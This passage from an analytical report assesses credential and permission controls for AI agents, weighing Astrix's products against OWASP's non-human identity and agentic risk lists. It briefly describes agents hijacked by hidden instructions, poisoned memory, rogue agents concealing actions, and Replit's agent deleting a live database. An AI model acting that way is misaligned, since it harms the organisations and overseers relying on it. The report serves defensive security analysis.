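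Agent Policies address part of the objection. Astrix makes its decision when the agent acts, so the rules apply even to steps nobody foresaw. If the sales agent turned to engineering data, the rule about Sentry would apply whatever the agent's reason. Ofek also overstates the novelty of agents when he says they differ from earlier identities "in kind". Employees change their aims too, and companies have long dealt with that by limiting what one person can do alone.

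But rules based on users, departments, platforms and resources don't take into account why an agent acts. Suppose the finance agent is allowed to read unpublished results and save documents in Notion. It could save the results on a Notion page that outsiders can open, and Astrix would check and allow both actions. NHI Mgmt Group's *Why is intent drift a governance risk for AI agents?* describes this as a general weakness of approving one action at a time. Cisco, Astrix's new owner, similarly warns in its *Zero Trust for Your Agentic AI Workforce Solution Brief* that trusted identities with approved access "can behave in unexpected ways".

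Cisco's Anthony Grieco told VentureBeat about similar-looking incidents in which agents pass every identity check and then take an action that nobody specifically authorized. Narrower permissions are a simpler remedy that would stop many of these incidents, but they would not stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its work.

A company can reduce that risk by dividing the work, so that the agent that reads unpublished results cannot save anything where outsiders can see it. It can also use software that compares the whole sequence of actions with the original request, which is closer to what Ofek proposes and could catch combinations nobody had thought to forbid. However, the software has to infer the agent's goal and may get it wrong, especially if an attacker has supplied a plausible reason. A read-only token blocks changes whatever the reason, so the comparison works best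 alongside narrow permissions.

### Tests and reviews

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of ACP or Agent Policies. Gartner's *Astrix Reviews and Ratings* has four customer ratings averaging 4.0 out of 5. G2's *Astrix AI Agent Security Platform Reviews* has one five-star review, which praises the simple interface. NHI Mgmt Group analyzed Agent Policies, but its analysis draws on Astrix's own announcement.

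A useful test would measure how often an agent can reach a blocked resource by another route, such as a script with its own key. It would also check whether an agent's action goes ahead or stops when Astrix's policy service does not respond, which Granot does not explain. Because Astrix no longer sells new standalone licences, testers would probably need to test these functions inside Cisco's products.

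## How the practices compare with OWASP's lists and official guidance

Without an independent test of Astrix's products, the closest thing to an outside check on Gour's advice is the 2025 Non-Human Identities (NHI) Top 10, which ranks risks involving the accounts and credentials that software uses. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community that offers free security guidance, publishes the list. The NHI Top 10 is one of OWASP's many ordinary projects, unlike the Top Ten of web application risks for which it is best known, which its *Project Leaders* page lists as a flagship project.

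### How OWASP ranked the risks

The contributors scored each risk on how easily an attacker can exploit it, how common it is, how hard it is to detect, and how much damage it can do. OWASP's *ランキング基準*, an unofficial Japanese translation of the ranking page, gives a scale from 1 to 3 on which a higher number always means a worse risk, so a weakness that is hard to detect gets a 3.

Improper offboarding came first. GitHub's *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025) records a revision that OWASP accepted that April. It rates improper offboarding as easy to exploit, widespread, hard to detect and technically severe, the top mark on all four criteria.

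OWASP scores each weakness as if the company already has it and the attacker knows how to use it. It counts the worst possible outcome as the impact, and it ignores both the company's defences and the likelihood of any particular threat. A company that already removes old credentials reliably should probably work on something else first. The "easy" rating also depends on who is attacking. OWASP acknowledges that the difficulty varies greatly with context, and it bases the rating on an insider, or an intruder already moving through the company's systems, who can tell which leftover credentials are useful.

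The revision also separated three situations, which the analyst's sales agent illustrates. If nobody needs the weekly report any more, the agent's credentials are "stale". If the analyst leaves and nobody takes over, they are "orphaned". If a colleague takes over but the analyst still has a copy of the API key, OWASP calls the analyst a "partially offboarded employee". OWASP's remedies are much the same as Astrix's. They include removing or transferring a departing employee's NHIs and periodically confirming that each NHI has an owner and a use.

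### Astrix's part in the list

This agreement is unsurprising, because Astrix helped write the list. Skverer, whose team studied the MCP servers, is the leader of the OWASP project and Astrix's head of research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tal Skverer*. In *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, a post on Astrix's website, Skverer (2025) explains "why we initiated" the project and credits contributors from Astrix, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca. The post also introduces a dashboard in Astrix's product that sorts a customer's problems under the ten headings. Orca Security also follows its explanation of the list with a section on how Orca can help.

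Some of the evidence also traces back to Astrix. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an article from a commercial partner that promotes Astrix's dashboard, supports the entry on excessive permissions by citing a finding that they caused 37% of security incidents involving NHIs. It credits a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, probably *The State of Non-Human Identity Security* (2024), a survey of 818 IT and security professionals that Astrix commissioned. The survey found that only 20% of organizations had formal processes for offboarding and revoking API keys. Astrix thus paid for research into poor offboarding, led the project that ranked it first, and sold a product to fix it. The advice may still be right, but its match with the list adds little evidence for it.

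There is still a good case for the list. Its contributors came from several companies with different products, so Astrix could not simply write down its own sales points, and anyone with a GitHub account can comment on the text. The list also draws on real breaches, which are evidence of risk no matter who sells a remedy. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* notes that OWASP cites intrusions at Microsoft, the Internet Archive and Okta. Two of the offboarding entry's four references cover real incidents, including one in which a former employee deleted a company's virtual servers. The other two are articles with identical titles, one from the Cloud Security Alliance and one from the vendor Oasis Security.

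It is harder to tell how much the breaches influenced the order, because Skverer does not give the number of breaches or explain how they changed a score. He writes that contributors reviewed breach data and industry reports and drew on their own experience. OWASP used a more rigorous method for its 2026 list of risks in language model applications. ReversingLabs reports that the team collected records of 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to sort, and tested the experts' vote against them.

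Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gives Gour's practices more independent support, though he was criticizing OWASP's list. He says in ReversingLabs' *OWASP NHI Top 10* that the list recasts the old problem of access control, and that many practitioners seem unaware of the considerable literature on it. If he is right, the case for limiting what a program can reach does not depend on Astrix's research or OWASP's vote.

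### Which risks the practices address

The table lists the ten risks in OWASP's order and matches them with Gour's practices. The matching is an interpretation and comes from neither OWASP nor Astrix.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Gour's closest practice |
|---|---|---|
| NHI1 Improper Offboarding | An identity outlives its owner or purpose | Ownership and lifecycle: direct match |
| NHI2 Secret Leakage | Keys end up where others can read them | Short-lived credentials: partial, since a leaked token soon expires |
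| NHI3 Vulnerable Third-Party NHI | A breach at a supplier exposes its customers | Inventory and least privilege: partial |
| NHI4 Insecure Authentication | Outdated login methods bypass stronger checks | Barely addressed |
| NHI5 Overprivileged NHI | An identity has more permissions than it needs | Least privilege: direct match |
| NHI6 Insecure Cloud Deployment Configurations | Systems that build and release software expose powerful credentials | Barely addressed |
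| NHI7 Long-Lived Secrets | A key stays valid for months or years | Short-lived credentials: direct match |
| NHI8 Environment Isolation | A test identity can reach live systems | Barely addressed |
| NHI9 NHI Reuse | Several applications share one identity | Inventory: partial, since it can reveal the sharing |
| NHI10 Human Use of NHI | A person works through a program's account | Barely addressed |

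The direct matches cover some serious mistakes. Under long-lived secrets, The Hacker News describes an access token that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally published on GitHub. The token stayed active for more than two years and gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data. If it had expired within an hour, almost no one who found it could have used it.

The most important gap in Gour's practices for agents is environment isolation. When the hacking group Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft, an OAuth app meant for testing had high privileges in live systems. Gour warns that companies neglect agents during experiments, but he advises finding and supervising them, not separating the experiment from the real customer database. Least privilege would close the gap only if whoever sets the permissions knows that the agent is a test. Astrix's product goes further than Gour's advice. According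 to Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, it labels identities by environment, detects when one crosses into another, and restricts test identities.

The last entry, human use of an NHI, covers cases such as a developer borrowing a service account, which makes it hard to establish who did what. Caulfield was concerned about the reverse, an agent that uses a person's password. This causes the same confusion, but the list doesn't cover it because the agent in his example has no NHI.

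Gour's Agent Policies, which check each action before it executes, have no close counterpart in the table because the NHI list is about credentials and how companies manage them. OWASP dealt with agents' actions in a separate list.

### Risks that do not come from credentials

Gour has quoted OWASP as saying that NHIs "play a key role in agentic AI security". The line probably comes from *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a catalogue of threats by OWASP's generative AI project, not from the list that Skverer led. Alvas, who runs Entro, another company that sells security for NHIs, reads that catalogue in *3 Takeaways from the OWASP Agentic AI Security Research* as showing that agents amplify existing threats more than they create new ones. The quotation supports Gour's claim that companies must secure the credentials agents use, but NHIs could play "a key role" even if many security problems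 had other causes.

The same OWASP project set out those causes in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which lists ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Only identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) is mainly about credentials. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. Astrix Security's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* calls ASI03 the "natural intersection" of the two lists and quotes a definition of an agent's identity that includes "delegated sessions" as well as keys and tokens. This definition covers at least some agents that act through an employee's access, which the NHI list misses.

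Credentials are involved in three more risks. An agent may misuse a legitimate tool (ASI02) because it has too many permissions, but an ambiguous prompt or a poisoned document can also cause this. This is the risk that Agent Policies address most directly. Supply-chain weaknesses (ASI04) include tampered tools and MCP servers, and resemble the Drift breach when the compromised component holds a customer's token. Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) lets an attacker send forged messages, which a receiving agent could reject if it had a reliable way to verify the sender.

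The other six risks have different sources. Hidden instructions can change an agent's goal (ASI01), as in the EchoLeak attack, which made an AI assistant leak data. An instruction in ordinary language can lead an agent to run an attacker's code (ASI05), and false information planted in its memory can alter its behaviour long afterwards (ASI06). One false signal can spread through a chain of automated systems (ASI08). A confident explanation can persuade a person to approve something harmful (ASI09). An agent can also go rogue (ASI10), which for Sotiropoulos and colleagues includes concealment and acting on its own initiative.

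Controls on credentials can limit the damage even when they do not address the cause. OWASP's example of a rogue agent is Replit's, which deleted a live database. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion. Such controls help least with misplaced trust. The finance agent, which can read the ledger but not change it, might give a convincing but wrong explanation for a fall in revenue. If an employee approves that explanation for the quarterly report, the company misinforms its shareholders even though every permission was correct.

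The agentic list is also a somewhat more independent check than the NHI list. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) counts more than 100 contributors, and its review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. But the field is small. One reviewer, Hyrum Anderson, worked at Cisco, which announced its purchase of Astrix five months later, and another, Chris Hughes, has written for Astrix.

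### Whether an inventory can keep up

In a Cloud Security Alliance article, *We are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security*, Banerjee (2026) accepts that the risks on the NHI list are real but argues that OWASP did not challenge the thinking behind them. He says companies still treat software identities as a kind of user account, to "inventory, rotate, and review periodically". Banerjee works for Saviynt, which sells identity software in the same market.

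Banerjee's best argument is that a list of credentials is out of date as soon as someone compiles it, because a credential in a modern cloud system may exist for only seconds or minutes. In 2026, attackers who had compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for weaknesses, stole credentials from machines that were building software and reused them within minutes. Banerjee wants companies to track where software is using its authority at each moment. Kevin Bocek of the security company Venafi has noticed the same gap, and told ReversingLabs that he would like OWASP to add the short-lived "workload identities" that companies issue to running programs.

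An inventory can instead record the permission profile or build system that issues the tokens, along with its owner and limits, rather than every token. These details change much more slowly than the tokens do. Astrix's Agent Control Plane already works from such profiles. Recording the source of the tokens answers Banerjee's point about keeping the list current, but not his point about theft, because a thief can use a valid token without changing anything in the inventory. The Trivy attack, like the Drift breach, is a warning that even a short-lived token can last long enough for a thief to use it.

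Banerjee is less fair to OWASP on ownership, which he calls a question that "no framework answers". OWASP's April 2025 revision told companies to make sure every NHI has an assigned owner. Its entries on offboarding and long-lived secrets both cover the problem in his own example, the Internet Archive breach, where attackers exploited credentials that had sat unused for nearly two years. But he improves on OWASP by asking who can shut an identity down immediately. An owner who has to file a request with another department can't do much during an attack like the one on Cloudflare, where the export took three minutes.

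On least privilege, Banerjee argues that permissions that start narrow grow as systems are connected to one another, and he cites the SolarWinds attack as a case of trust building up this way. He would add expiry by default, access tied to a purpose, and automatic revocation when behaviour changes. Gour already recommends expiry by default. Access tied to a purpose, like Ofek's proposal, depends on software correctly inferring an agent's goal.

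### Guidance from bodies that do not sell security products

OWASP, which sells no agent security product, largely agrees with Gour in its later guidance. Alvas reports in *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide* that the July 2025 guide tells developers to plan how they will handle secrets from the design phase and to avoid hard-coding them. VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes a newer report that calls for clear ownership, permissions and lifecycle controls for agents' identities. The newer report also recommends that companies be able to monitor and stop agents in near real time, and it emphasises supervising behaviour more than Gour does.

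These documents show only limited government involvement. NIST's place on the review board means that someone from the agency commented on a draft, not that NIST recommends the contents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also quote an unnamed national cybersecurity agency praising the document as clear and well structured, but praise for the writing does not commit the agency to any particular control. Elad Luz of Oasis Security told ReversingLabs that regulations and industry standards were beginning to require owners, attestation and access reviews for NHIs. He did not name any of them, and his company sells software for this purpose.

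The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, maintains the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security measures. For its guidance on agents, it partnered with two vendors, Astrix and Cequence. The center's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Unite to Deliver Actionable Guidance* (2025) announced plans for two companion guides to the Controls, one on the lifecycle of AI agents and one on MCP, scheduled for release in early 2026. Astrix was to contribute its knowledge of agents, MCP servers and NHIs, and Cequence its experience with securing APIs. If the resulting guides recommend what Gour recommends, their agreement with him is no more independent than the NHI Top 10's. The existing CIS Controls are a better test because the center published them before the partnership began.
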